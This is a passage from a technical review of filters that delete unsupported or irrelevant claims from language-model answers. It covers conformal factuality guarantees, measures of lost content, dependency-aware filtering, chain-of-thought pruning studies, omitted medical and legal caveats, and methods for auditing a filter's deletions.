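The first part, $1 - \Pr(N)$, is the share of empty answers. For GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions at the 95% target, the formula gives $1 - 0.172 + 0.172 \times 0.891$, or about 0.98. Empty answers contribute 0.83 of that, and a filter that deleted every claim would score 1.

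In one case, a stricter target mainly produced more empty answers. When Rehman and Yeh raised the target rate of full support for GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions from 80% to 95% in the multi-hop study, the share of non-empty answers fell from 64.60% to 9.70%. The share of those non-empty answers that were fully supported rose only from 70.28% to 71.72%. The overall rate of full support was 96.43%, which met the stricter target, but more than one in four non-empty answers still contained an unsupported claim.

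A developer therefore needs to know at least the non-empty rate, claim retention, and the share of non-empty answers that are fully supported. These numbers don't measure whether the remaining text answers the question.

### Measuring the damage done by filtering

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure called sufficient correctness (SC). It is the share of filtered answers that contain enough correct information to recover the answer to the question, judged against a reference text.

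A low SC has two possible causes. The filter may have deleted something essential, or the original answer may never have contained it. The conditional version (CSC) separates the two by counting only questions whose unfiltered answer was sufficient. If $y_i$ is the original answer to question $i$ and $y'_i$ the filtered one, then

$$\text{SC} = \frac{\text{number of sufficient } y'_i}{\text{number of questions}}, \qquad \text{CSC} = \frac{\text{number of sufficient } y'_i}{\text{number of sufficient } y_i}.$$

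Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 80 of its answers are sufficient, and 60 remain sufficient after filtering. SC is 60% (60 of 100) and CSC is 75% (60 of 80). The filter made a quarter of the sufficient answers insufficient, and the other 20 answers were already insufficient before filtering.

Chen and colleagues found that CSC always matched or exceeded SC. The formulas guarantee this, because both have the same numerator and CSC's denominator can't be larger. The result is therefore not evidence that filtering mostly preserves useful content, although the paper treats it that way in places. The gap between CSC and SC reflects only how often the original answers were insufficient. The damage done by the filter is the difference between CSC and 100%.

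CSC comes closest of these measures to testing whether needed statements survive, but it can miss the loss of a safety warning. The filtered kettle answer still explains how to remove limescale, so a checker would probably call it sufficient even without the bleach warning. To catch that loss, the definition of "sufficient" would have to include the warnings and conditions a reader needs to use the answer safely.

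### Which scores keep more correct claims

Chen and colleagues also compared ways of scoring claims. They used biographies, mathematics problems and Natural Questions, and gave the models a reference text for each question. gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, split the answers into claims and labeled them. One of their main measures was power, the average share of true claims that filtering keeps.

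Numeric scores worked better than yes/no scores for every model in their main comparison. In the search experiments described earlier, two small judges agreed with people far better on yes/no labels than on grades, but conformal filtering uses scores differently. It has to rank the claims, and yes/no scores give all accepted claims the same rank. If unsupported claims get a "yes" in too many of the labelled answers, the only safe threshold is above "yes", and the filter deletes everything.

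Asking the model for a score five times and averaging the results also helped consistently, presumably because averaging removed some of the random variation. Asking the model to reason step by step or to point out the supporting evidence helped only in some cases. Giving it the reference text increased power and the non-empty rate.

Larger scoring models were not reliably better. Bigger Llama models improved the results, but the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters preserved sufficient answers as well as the one with 32 billion. The gpt-oss model with 120 billion parameters had no consistent advantage over the one with 20 billion. Since a filter calls its scoring model at least once for every claim, a developer should test a small model before paying for a large one.

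Small entailment models needed even less computation. On biographies, a DeBERTa model that estimates whether the reference text entails the claim did as well as the language models or better. On mathematics problems, the language models kept more true claims and left fewer answers empty. Chen and colleagues report a more than 100-fold saving in computation, but their own estimates for DeBERTa and gpt-oss-20b differ by a factor of about 29.

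At strict targets, all of the scoring methods kept few of the true claims. The entailment results apply only to factual support. A reference text can entail a statement that is irrelevant to the question, so this kind of entailment model can't replace a relevance judge.

### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee depends on labelled examples that resemble the answers being filtered. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues set the threshold with 50 examples written by GPT-4 and then filtered answers from smaller open models. The share of fully correct answers fell below the target, especially for mathematics problems. With Qwen3-4B, filtering with some of the entailment scores still met the target but kept far fewer true claims, and with Llama 3.2 3B it missed the target. A developer who changes the model that writes the answers should therefore recalibrate the threshold.

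In another experiment, some of the true claims in the test answers were replaced with plausible false ones. The share of fully correct answers dropped sharply, and on mathematics problems this happened even when only 10% of the claims were false. Adding false claims to the calibration examples restored the guarantee if there were enough of them, but it also raised the threshold and left many more answers empty.

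A 95% guarantee also depends on the standard of whoever labelled the examples, and labellers disagree. Two graduate students checked 200 claims about biographies and agreed with each other on only 73.0%. The model gpt-5-nano agreed with one student on 76.5% and the other on 77.0%, so it was about as reliable as a person. Relevance labels would probably be even less consistent, since people often disagree about what an answer should include.

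Even when the data doesn't change, the average can hide differences between topics. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) calibrated one threshold for eight topics, with the target that all surviving claims would be correct in 80% of answers. For Mistral 7B, the result was 86% for answers about inventions but only 73% for those about landmarks.

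### Methods that keep more claims

Improving the scores can help a filter keep more claims. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, combined four kinds of score and learned the weights that preserved the most claims. At a 90% target on medical questions, average retention rose from 24% to 39%.

Another option is to lower the target when it would remove most of the answer. Cherian and colleagues also let the target vary with the question, aiming to keep at least 70% of the claims each time. In their example, a question about how often a shingles vaccine is required, the filter deleted nearly the whole answer at a fixed 90% target but kept almost all of it at 63%. The reader sees the lower figure alongside the text. Across many answers, these figures ranged from 50% to 85% and matched the actual rates of correctness well.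 Showing the figure is honest, but a patient may not know what to do with medical advice that has a 63% chance of being free of errors.

*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces MACI, a method that applies the threshold to the estimated probability that all the surviving claims are true, instead of comparing each claim with the worst mistake in the calibration examples. MACI ranks the claims by their estimated probability of being true and multiplies these probabilities in order, stopping before the product falls below the threshold. With probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.80, the running products are 0.99, 0.96, 0.91 and 0.73, so the first three claims survive at a threshold of 0.9. MACI uses a weighted average of estimates from three large language models and sets a separate threshold for each group of questions.

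The table shows the share of claims kept by the basic method, Cherian and colleagues' method with a fixed target, and MACI.

| Answers | Target | Basic | Cherian and colleagues | MACI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 80% | 6% | 56% | 71% |
| Medical questions | 90% | 2% | 31% | 50% |
| Medical questions | 95% | 1% | 18% | 30% |
| Biographies | 80% | 2% | 19% | 43% |
| Biographies | 90% | 1% | 11% | 25% |
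| Biographies | 95% | 1% | 6% | 13% |

MACI kept the most claims in every row. Part of the improvement probably comes from its better scores, because the older methods relied on scores based on whether a model gives consistent answers when asked repeatedly. At a 95% target, even MACI deleted 70% of the claims in medical answers and 87% of those in biographies.

MACI can also miss its target when the test questions differ from the calibration questions. When Noh and colleagues calibrated it on easier medical questions and tested it on harder ones, the surviving claims were all true in only 65% to 77% of answers, depending on the group, against a target of 80%. Resampling the calibration examples to look more like the test questions raised the share of such answers in the worst group from 65% to 84%, but lowered retention from 77% to 56%.

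Some adaptive methods make a filter more consistent across topics without keeping more text. Rubashevskii and colleagues trained a small network to adjust the threshold to each prompt, which brought all eight topics to within two percentage points of the 80% target. Filtered text about inventions and landmarks became about equally reliable. But the filter still removed 82.0% of Mistral 7B's correct claims, compared with 82.2% for a single threshold. It deleted less where the single threshold had been too strict and more where it had been too lenient.

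All of these methods treat an answer as a collection of separate claims. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the approach to reasoning in which one claim depends on another.

### A guarantee for needed statements

A developer whose main worry is false deletion can calibrate the threshold to limit that instead. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues, 2025) does this for summaries made by selecting sentences from a document. People or models mark the important sentences in a set of example documents. For each document, the program finds the lowest score among the important sentences, which is the highest threshold that would keep them all. It sorts these $n$ scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold to the one in position $\lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor$, rounding down. All the important sentences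 in a new document then survive with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

Suppose the lowest-scoring needed statements in nine labelled answers have scores of 0.12, 0.20, 0.33, 0.41, 0.52, 0.58, 0.66, 0.71 and 0.80. For an 80% guarantee, $\alpha$ is 0.2 and the threshold is the second value, 0.20. In the kettle answer, the filter would then delete only the remark about tea. It would keep the bleach warning, which has a score of 0.35, and the remark about steel, glass and plastic. With the same 80% target, the factual version of the calibration gave a threshold of 0.68. If there are too few examples for the chosen target, the version used here must keep everything, while the factual version must delete everything.

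A developer can also accept losing some important sentences. The next table shows how much text the program could remove using Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores while keeping at least 80% of the important sentences in at least 80% of documents.

| Documents | Important sentences | Sentences removed |
|---|---|---|
| Company earnings calls | 10% | 37% |
| Chinese customer-service conversations | 27% | 49% |
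| News articles | 10% | 26% |
| Scientific papers (abstract, introduction and conclusion) | 6% | 41% |
| Conversations between doctors and patients | 81% | 14% |

In earnings calls, 90% of the sentences were unimportant, but the program could safely remove only 37%. A guarantee against false deletion therefore leaves a lot of clutter, at least with the scores that current judges produce. The guarantee is worth the extra clutter in a medical answer, but probably not in a list of film recommendations. A filter for answers might safely remove even less, because a typical answer has far less irrelevant text than these source documents.

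The calibration needs few labeled documents. Kuwahara and colleagues used 100 per collection and got comparable results with 50. They suggest that users could label their own examples, because a doctor and a hospital administrator may need different parts of the same notes. The labels in most of their collections came from models or text similarity, so the guarantee applied to those labels, not to what an expert would need.

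Telling a model to keep the important content was less reliable. When Kuwahara and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to summarize earnings calls and retain a given share of the important information, it did so for only 55% to 70% of the calls, against a target of 80%. Selecting the sentences first and then asking the model to rewrite them as a fluent summary worked much better, though the rewriting lost some of the selected content. A filter that rewrites the statements it keeps could lose content in the same way.

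Deleting more sentences after the calibrated step can also break the guarantee. *CARE* (2026) describes a tool that flags important source sentences that a medical summary may have missed. In one test, the tool calibrated a threshold for importance, then used a second, uncalibrated check to drop sentences that the summary seemed to cover already. The reported violation rate reached 49.8%. Removing the second check restored the guarantee, but doctors would have had to review 1.1 to 2.3 times as many sentences as with a method that calibrated both checks together.

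A filter that removes irrelevant statements and then redundant ones has the same structure. If its developer calibrates only the relevance threshold, the redundancy check can still delete a needed statement that the relevance check was guaranteed to keep.

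## Needed statements that look irrelevant on their own

The threshold controls how much text a filter deletes, but even a good judge may give some needed statements a low score. These statements matter because of what they add to other statements, and a judge that compares each statement only with the question can miss that. The examples below are invented.

| Kind | Question | Statement kept | Statement deleted | What the reader wrongly concludes |
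|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise | How many tins of paint do I need? | You need two tins. | A five-litre tin covers about 60 square metres. | Two tins of any size are enough. |
| Definition | How long is the guarantee on this electric bike? | Major parts have a five-year guarantee. | "Major parts" means the motor and the frame. | The battery has a five-year guarantee too. |
| Condition | When do I get my deposit back? | The landlord will return it within 14 days. | This applies only once you have handed in all the keys. | The money will come even if a key is missing. |
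| Exception | Is the museum free on Sundays? | Entry is free on Sundays. | The dinosaur exhibition always needs a paid ticket. | The dinosaur exhibition is free on Sundays. |
| Warning | How do I get stuck bread out of a toaster? | Lift it out with wooden tongs. | Unplug the toaster first. | It is safe to reach into a toaster that is plugged in. |
| Correction of a false assumption | Which form renews my lifetime fishing licence? | Form B renews a fishing licence. | Lifetime licences never need renewing. | The licence will expire unless the user sends in form B. |

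A strong judge would probably keep some of these, but the usual prompt doesn't ask it to look for such links. It asks how well a statement $s$ fits the question. What matters to the reader is how much worse the answer $A$ becomes without the statement:

$$\Delta(s) = U(A) - U(A \setminus \{s\})$$

Here $U$ is the usefulness of a set of statements. "Unplug the toaster first" is useless as a complete answer, but next to the instruction about tongs it can prevent an electric shock. A judge that sees only the question and the statement must score it the same in both cases. Showing the judge the surrounding paragraph, as Jung and colleagues do, helps only if the paragraph contains the linked statement and the definition of relevance counts the link between the two.

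### Keeping a claim with the claims it rests on

The conformal filters in the previous section decide separately whether to keep each claim, so they can remove one that a later claim depends on. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) gives an example from the proof that the square root of 2 is irrational. The claim "$p^2$ is even" is justified only if the text still contains the earlier claim that $p^2 = 2q^2$.

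In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues therefore set a stricter requirement. An answer is coherently factual if a reader can deduce each claim from the claims before it, the question and a body of accepted facts. Their filter works as follows:

1. GPT-4o receives the list of claims and draws a graph, with an arrow from one claim to another if the second relies on the first.
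2. GPT-4 writes five alternative answers, and each claim gets a confidence score based on how many of them support it.
3. The program drops every claim that scores below a threshold, then every claim that relies on a dropped one, directly or through other claims.
4. The program sets the threshold from labelled answers, as other conformal filters do, but the target is the share of outputs that are coherently factual.

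One published example has four claims. The question is how much John pays in total for physical therapy if he goes twice a week for six weeks, two hours at a time, at $125 an hour. The scores below are invented. The combined score averages a claim's own score with the median score of all the claims that rely on it, which is one of the paper's scoring methods.

| Claim | Relies on | Own score | Combined score |
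|---|---|---|---|
| 1. He went to therapy 12 times. | – | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 2. Each session cost $250. | – | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 3. So he paid 250 × 12 = $3,000. | 1 and 2 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 4. The answer is 3,000. | 3 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With a threshold of 0.6, independent filtering keeps claims 1, 3 and 4. All three are true, but the reader can't tell where the 250 comes from. If the program applies the dependence rule to the claims' own scores, it drops claim 2 and then claims 3 and 4, which depend on it, leaving only the number of visits. Using the combined scores raises claim 2's score, because the claims built on it score high, and the program keeps all four. In the published outputs for this problem, the independent filter dropped claim 2 and the coherent filter kept all four.

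On competition mathematics problems, the coherent filter kept close to 80% of the claims at 90% factuality, and nearly 90% of them at 85% factuality. But at the 90% target, only 64% of the error-free outputs contained a correct final answer, the same share as with independent filtering. One example problem asks how many $1,000 pairs of shoes Jessica can buy in a year if she saves $500 a month. The coherent filter kept the step showing that she saves $6,000 a year but left out the answer. The independent filter skipped a step but gave the answer, six pairs, so most readers would prefer its output.

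The coherent output was more useful to build on. Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave a model each question with its filtered answer and asked it to complete the solution. They counted the result as correct only if all the new claims and reasoning were correct.

| Target | Errors with no starting text | Errors after coherent filtering | Errors after independent filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 28% | 10% | 26% |
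| 90% | 28% | 11% | 17% |
| 85% | 28% | 14% | 19% |

The two filters may have left different amounts of text at the same target, which could explain part of the difference. Missing steps also led a model checking for errors to report false ones. When GPT-4o checked outputs written by GPT-4, it reported a false error in 32% of the independently filtered outputs and 17% of the coherent ones.

A relevance filter could use the same graph but would need a different rule. When a claim may be false, it makes sense to drop everything that rests on it. But a premise that a relevance judge rejects is usually true, so the program can put it back whenever a kept statement relies on it. That would restore the size of the paint tins and the definition of "major parts".

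The graph would not preserve the exception or the warning in the first table. Free entry on Sundays can't be deduced from the fact that the dinosaur exhibition costs money, so the graph would have no arrow from the exception to the rule. A developer would have to add a second kind of arrow, from a limit or correction to the statement it applies to, and make the filter keep both whenever it keeps that statement. Rubin-Toles and colleagues did not test such a graph. Their definition of coherence also doesn't require relevance, so a true but pointless remark counts as coherent.

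The graph can be wrong. GPT-4o's first ten graphs all met the paper's definition, but only four of Llama 3.1 70B's first ten did. GPT-4o had trouble with long solutions, and when the researchers tried biographies, the graphs were nonsensical and contained loops, because facts about a life mostly don't follow from one another. In many everyday answers, the statements probably depend on one another more than in a biography but less than in a proof. A later paper, *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (2026), uses the same kind of graph while the model is still reasoning.

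### Deleting steps from a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers can test objectively whether a step was needed by deleting it and checking whether the final answer is still correct. The results only partly apply to trimming the answers themselves, because an answer has to inform a person, who may need a caveat that has no effect on the result.

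Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Verbosity-Aware Rationale Reduction*, use a measure that closely resembles $\Delta(s)$. Let $x$ be the question, $R$ the full reasoning and $y$ the correct answer. The "verbosity" of a sentence $s$ is

$$\text{verbosity}(s) = \log \frac{p(y \mid x,\, R \setminus \{s\})}{p(y \mid x,\, R)}.$$

If the result is zero or higher, the model assigns the correct answer at least as much probability without the sentence, so the program may delete it. One version also requires that the deletion not raise the probability of wrong answers more than that of the correct one. The program deletes sentences from the training examples while it trains the model, so the model learns to write shorter reasoning. The table shows the results for Mistral 7B on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions. Lengths are in generated tokens.

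| Sentences deleted in training | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K length | StrategyQA accuracy | StrategyQA length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 123 | 74.7% | 46 |
| Those that pass the verbosity test | 55.0% | 100 | 78.2% | 35 |
| The first sentence, always | 38.4% | 87 | 73.0% | 24 |
| The first two sentences, always | 23.5% | 48 | 73.8% | 10 |
| Random sentences | 25.9% | 64 | 72.4% | 23 |

Selective deletion barely lowered accuracy on arithmetic and improved it on the yes/no questions, where even crude deletion did little harm. Random deletion also removed more text than the verbosity test did, so the comparison between them isn't entirely fair. Always deleting the first sentence is a more informative test. It lowered arithmetic accuracy by 17 points, even though Jang and colleagues had found in a pilot test that early sentences usually had the least effect on the answer's probability.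 A rule that is right on average can still delete a sentence that a particular solution needs.

The verbosity test also requires the correct answer, which is available for training examples but not when a filter shortens a reply to a new question.

The effect of removing a step also depends on its purpose. In *Can Pruning Improve Reasoning?*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) had a model turn each chain of thought into a graph and separate the core reasoning from verification, the steps that check earlier work. They then trained two small models on versions of the chains with different parts removed and averaged each model's accuracy over five benchmarks.

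| Steps deleted from the training text | Llama 8B accuracy | Llama 8B length | Qwen 7B accuracy | Qwen 7B length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | 4,556 | 57.0% | 4,344 |
| All verification | 62.9% | 4,295 | 63.0% | 3,931 |
| All core reasoning | 38.1% | 1,682 | 41.5% | 777 |
| The whole chain | 10.4% | 475 | 18.1% | 462 |

Removing all verification helped both models, but Zhao and colleagues overstate the result by calling the gains consistent. At the three settings where they removed only part of the verification, the Llama model's accuracy was 53.6% to 57.1%, lower than with no deletion. More than half of its gain from full removal came from one benchmark, where accuracy rose from 65% to 80%.

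*LIMOPro* (2025) also keeps every step of the core deduction and deletes only unimportant checks and corrections, which it finds partly by looking for phrases such as "Let me check". That is reasonable for a model's remarks to itself, but in an answer to a reader, a similar rule could delete "Check first that the kettle holds no bleach-based cleaner", because an instruction can look like a model checking its own work.

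Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning the Unsurprising*, shorten reasoning about programming problems in two stages. A language model first writes a short, direct solution and uses it as a guide to remove unnecessary steps from the long one. The program then deletes the steps whose first token was easiest to predict. Its measure, surprisal, is

$$S(x_t) = -\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_t$ is the first token of a step and $x_{<t}$ is the text before it. A low value suggests that the step merely continues what came before. The next table shows results on 268 recent programming problems for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, trained on differently shortened reasoning.

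| Training text | Problems solved | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 31.0% | 8,289 |
| Both stages | 36.2% | 6,035 |
| Only the model's deletions | 31.7% | 8,061 |
| Only deletion by surprisal | 35.1% | 7,735 |
| Single words deleted (Selective Context) | 16.8% | 8,558 |

In the stage most like a relevance judge, a model removes what it considers unnecessary. This stage achieved little on its own, even though the model had a correct solution as a guide. Deleting single words nearly halved the share of problems solved and didn't shorten the model's reasoning, which is a good reason to delete whole steps instead.

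Surprisal can't distinguish warnings from tangents. In an answer about limescale, a warning about bleach and a remark about tea are both unexpected, so a filter that keeps unexpected sentences in order to preserve warnings would also keep the remark about tea.

Other experiments measured how deleting steps from a chain of thought affects accuracy. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) scored steps by their contribution to the answer. Removing the lower-scoring half preserved most of the model's accuracy, but removing the highest-scoring steps first reduced it quickly. *ChainPrune* (2026) reports 28.1% fewer tokens on average with equal or better accuracy. In *Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), accuracy fell from 98.95% with the full reasoning to 93.70% after pruning, and to 73.60% after simply cutting the text to the same length.

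*Making Slow Thinking Faster* (2025) removed the steps in which a model was least uncertain about its next words. Accuracy stayed at 74% with 80% of the steps removed. With 90% removed, it fell to 68%, or to 70% when a placeholder marked each gap. The difference is small, but a filter could also mark its deletions for human readers.

### Importance changes as text disappears

Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, give a reason to score the remaining statements again after deleting some. Their program removes one token at a time from a chain of thought. At each step it tries deleting each token, removes the one whose deletion least reduces the probability of the remaining reasoning and the answer, and then scores all the remaining tokens again.

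Token scores calculated on the full text became poor predictors of later deletions. Scores calculated shortly before each round of deletions were much better predictors, because a token's importance depended on the remaining text. The same is probably true of statements. If an answer gives both a rule and a worked example, either may be dispensable until the other is deleted. Rescoring the remaining statements after every deletion would sometimes prevent both from being deleted, but deleting 10 of 50 statements would then take 455 judge calls instead of 50.

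The models did appear to encode which tokens mattered. Singh and Hakkani-Tür trained a small network on 200 problems to predict the effect of deleting a token. The network's input was the model's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. On 1,000 new problems, its predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the real effects.

However, the words that mattered least to the model included some that a reader needs. The program kept equations and mathematical symbols longest and removed pronouns and other referring words early, along with much of the arithmetic expressed in words. Without the referring words, a person may not know what a statement is about, even if the model can still calculate the result. Models trained on the shortened reasoning still learned from it, and did better than models trained on reasoning cut to the same length by other deletion methods.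 Deleting 30% of the tokens mostly damaged the surface of the text, but the study did not establish how much deletion makes it unsuitable for people.

### Caveats lost from scientific, medical and legal text

Models that shorten text for people often lose the limits on a claim. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it did any of the following:

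- applied to a whole category instead of a stated number or group of people
- used the present tense, as if the result held in general
- recommended an action

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. When ChatGPT-4o summarized the same abstracts, 65 of its summaries contained one, and 80 did when the prompt asked it to avoid inaccuracies. Claude models added the fewest broad conclusions. For full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in experts' summaries for a medical journal's digest.

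Some of these changes are harmless. "The drug reduces pain" is broader than "the drug reduced pain", but the tense alone would mislead few readers. The models date from March 2025 or earlier, and they were rewriting text, not selecting statements. A filter that returns the original sentences can't change their tense, but it can also make a claim too broad by deleting "The trial included only adults under 65".

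Experts value this kind of statement. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), the specialists praised summaries of controversial topics that included explanations of contraindications or statements that it was too early for a firm conclusion. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) collected complaints about software that writes notes on medical consultations. According to GPT-4o's summary of the complaints, the notes often omitted or poorly summarized surgical risks and alternative treatments.

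The missing advice can be specific to the patient's condition. *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models* examined answers for people with diabetic kidney disease and found risks from omissions even without filtering. It recommends that answers include monitoring and sick-day advice (what to do when ill) where relevant, and warns that generic disclaimers are unlikely to make up for what is missing. A filter that kept "consult your doctor" but deleted the sick-day advice would add to these omissions.

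A model may lose less needed content when it works on smaller sections. In *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries*, medical experts rated simplified hospital letters as complete in 78% of 60 ratings when the model rewrote the whole text at once, and in 92% when it worked segment by segment. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).

In law, leaving out the reasons can change what a decision stands for. *TriBench-Ko* (2026) describes a summary of a South Korean judgment that correctly reported why a contract was void but left out the lower court's reasoning, the Supreme Court's rebuttal and the fact that the plaintiff's filing remained valid. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, accepted the summary, but the legal expert rejected it. *JUDGEBERT* (2025) gives the example of a simplified insurance clause that no longer states the maximum amount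 covered, so the customer might expect the insurer to pay for everything.

A second judge is unlikely to notice such losses if it only reads the shortened text and looks for problems. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this with clinical notes based on consultation transcripts. They removed a fact from some copies of the notes and added or altered one in others, then had judges assess each version against the transcript.

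The eight judge designs scored the flawed note below the intact one in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, counting ties as half. They did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs when the error was a missing fact, and chance is 50%. The best design that gave numeric scores flagged 8.3% of the incomplete notes, but also 6.5% of the intact ones. These judges all used the same GPT-family model with reasoning switched off. A Gemini-family judge did better on single notes but still found additions and alterations far more easily than omissions.

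The judge detected omissions better when it had specific facts to look for. When a model first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one, it flagged 24.6% of the incomplete notes and 2.7% of the intact ones. A single prompt that carried out the same procedure flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Both methods still missed most of the incomplete notes.

It is also difficult to judge how much an omission matters. When two frontier models graded the importance of the same details, their agreement was low, with a kappa of only 0.18. Another pair of models, using a written rubric, reached 0.66 on a larger set of details. A developer who asks a judge to protect "important" statements should define "important".

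Doctors also miss omissions in medical summaries. *CARE* reports a preliminary study of 75 reviews in which clinicians working without help found 50.4% of the omissions. When a tool flagged possible omissions, coverage rose to 79.0% with no increase in review time. The clinicians' own detection rose only to 60.3%, which means that much of the improvement came from the flags themselves.

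## Testing a filter and limiting the damage

The obvious way to test a relevance filter is to score answers for relevance before and after filtering. As with the answer-relevancy formula, a filter can hardly fail this test. Suppose an answer has $n$ statements with an average score of $\bar{s}$, and the filter deletes one that scored $s_k$. The average changes by

$$\frac{\bar{s} - s_k}{n - 1},$$

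which is positive whenever the deleted statement scored below average. The average for the kettle answer is 0.67. Deleting only the remark about tea raises it to 0.77, and deleting only the bleach warning raises it to 0.73. Deleting everything except the instruction to boil the vinegar and water raises it to 0.95. A different judge would give different scores, but models tend to agree with one another more than with people, so many of the same deletions would probably raise its average too.

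Relevance scores are also a poor guide to completeness. Nakarmi, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance is not enough*, built a system that answers residents' questions about water quality, such as whether a measured lead level is harmful. Two annotators rated the completeness of 648 answers on a five-point scale. To be rated highly, an answer had to explain what the findings mean for the reader and what remains uncertain. The Ragas score for answer relevance had a correlation of only 0.05 with these ratings. Together with a score for the relevance of the retrieved text, it explained about 1% of their variation. The annotators agreed with each other fairly well (a kappa of 0.65), so careless rating is unlikely to explain the weak correlation.

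Judges did better when they rated completeness directly. An ordinary judge's ratings correlated with the annotators' at 0.41. Fine-tuning Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model, on part of the human ratings produced a judge that reached 0.73. That judge learned the standard of two people on one subject, so a developer working on another subject would have to collect new ratings.

### Reading the deletions

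To find out what a filter loses, people have to read what it deleted. A workable audit has four steps:

1. Run the filter on several hundred answers of the kind it will handle, and save every deleted statement with its place in the original answer.
2. Draw a random sample of the deleted statements and mix in some kept ones, so that the readers can't tell what the filter decided.
3. Show two readers the question and the full original answer with one statement highlighted. Ask whether the answer would be incomplete, misleading or wrong without it.
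4. Count the deleted statements that the readers call needed, and calculate an interval around their share.

Readers checking the deletions need to see the full answer because many false deletions look harmless on their own. Alyosify and colleagues found the damage from their 936 deletions only by reading them in context, after an automatic measure had failed to detect it.

The interval shows how much a small audit can prove. In each row below, readers find that 10% of the sampled deletions were false.

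| Deletions read | False deletions found | 95% interval for the true share |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 4% to 21% |
| 200 | 20 | 7% to 15% |
| 800 | 80 | 8% to 12% |

If readers find no false deletions in a sample of $n$, the true share is probably below $3/n$, or 1% for a sample of 300. These calculations assume independent errors, but statements from the same answer often share a mistake, which makes the real interval wider. Fox and colleagues had a similar problem with clinical notes based on the same consultation, so they resampled whole consultations to calculate their intervals. A developer can resample whole answers in the same way.

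The share of deletions that are false differs from the share of needed statements that the filter loses. Suppose 1,000 answers contain ten needed statements each, and the filter makes 2,000 deletions, of which 10% are false. The filter has then lost 200 of 10,000 needed statements, or 2%. If the losses are spread at random, about 18% of the answers are missing at least one needed statement.

Reading what a filter deleted can't reveal what it wrongly kept, because that text is still in the answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) learned this while building a test from Taiwanese exam papers for *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*. One filter was meant to remove questions that depend on a missing picture. A loose version looked for the Chinese character for "figure" and also deleted questions about library science, because the word for "books" contains that character. Another filter, meant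 to catch questions in English, at first deleted 18,634 valid medical questions.

Huang and colleagues could find and correct these errors because they could look through the deleted questions. They considered the problem solved after removing 6,113 picture-dependent questions, but found and withdrew another 2,180 only after reviewing all 148 subjects. A filter for answers needs the same checks on both the deleted and the kept text.

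### Completeness before and after

Reviewing deletions one at a time can miss the combined effect of several. If a filter deletes both copies of a repeated instruction, readers may judge each copy dispensable because the other repeats it, even though the instruction is now gone. Comparing the whole answer before and after filtering reveals the loss.

In *Beyond Pointwise Scores*, Yu, Seedat and colleagues (2025) describe a method that needs an expert's answer to each question. They used 224 questions about US law, each with an answer in which legal editors had separated the required information from helpful additions. A model turns the required information into yes/no criteria, such as whether an answer names a particular deadline. A judge then checks a new answer against each criterion. The share of criteria the new answer meets is its recall, $R$.

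To test a filter, a developer can calculate recall for the original answer $A$ and the filtered answer $A'$:

$$\text{loss} = R(A) - R(A').$$

For the kettle answer, the required points might be the mixture, the boiling and waiting, the rinsing, and the check for bleach. The original includes all four and the filtered version includes three, so the loss in recall is 0.25. Deleting text can't raise recall if the judge is consistent, so a filter can't improve its result by deleting more. But a filter that deletes nothing has no loss, so the developer also has to report how much text the filter removed. Conditional sufficient correctness makes a similar comparison but uses a single verdict for each answer.

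The judge's recall scores correlated at 0.80 with those of legal experts on 100 answers. Only one expert assessed each answer, so the study doesn't show how well two experts would agree. When experts reviewed all 979 generated criteria, they modified 11.95%, discarded 0.7% and added another 2%. The expert answers take the most work. Yu and colleagues estimate that an expert can need up to an hour to write or evaluate one example, which is practical for a fixed set of test questions but not for every question a user asks.

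Average recall can stay high even when a text has lost something important. In the study by Fox and colleagues, one method checked each clinical note for about 38 facts. Intact notes contained 95.3% of the facts on average, and notes with one fact removed contained 92.9%, a difference too small to tell them apart reliably. With a cut-off on the average, the method flagged 7.6% of the incomplete notes. When it used the same verdicts but flagged any note missing a critical fact, it flagged 20.6%. The false-alarm rate was 2.1% in both cases. A filter test should therefore mark some points as critical and count an answer as damaged if it loses any of them.

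### When half the removals are mistakes

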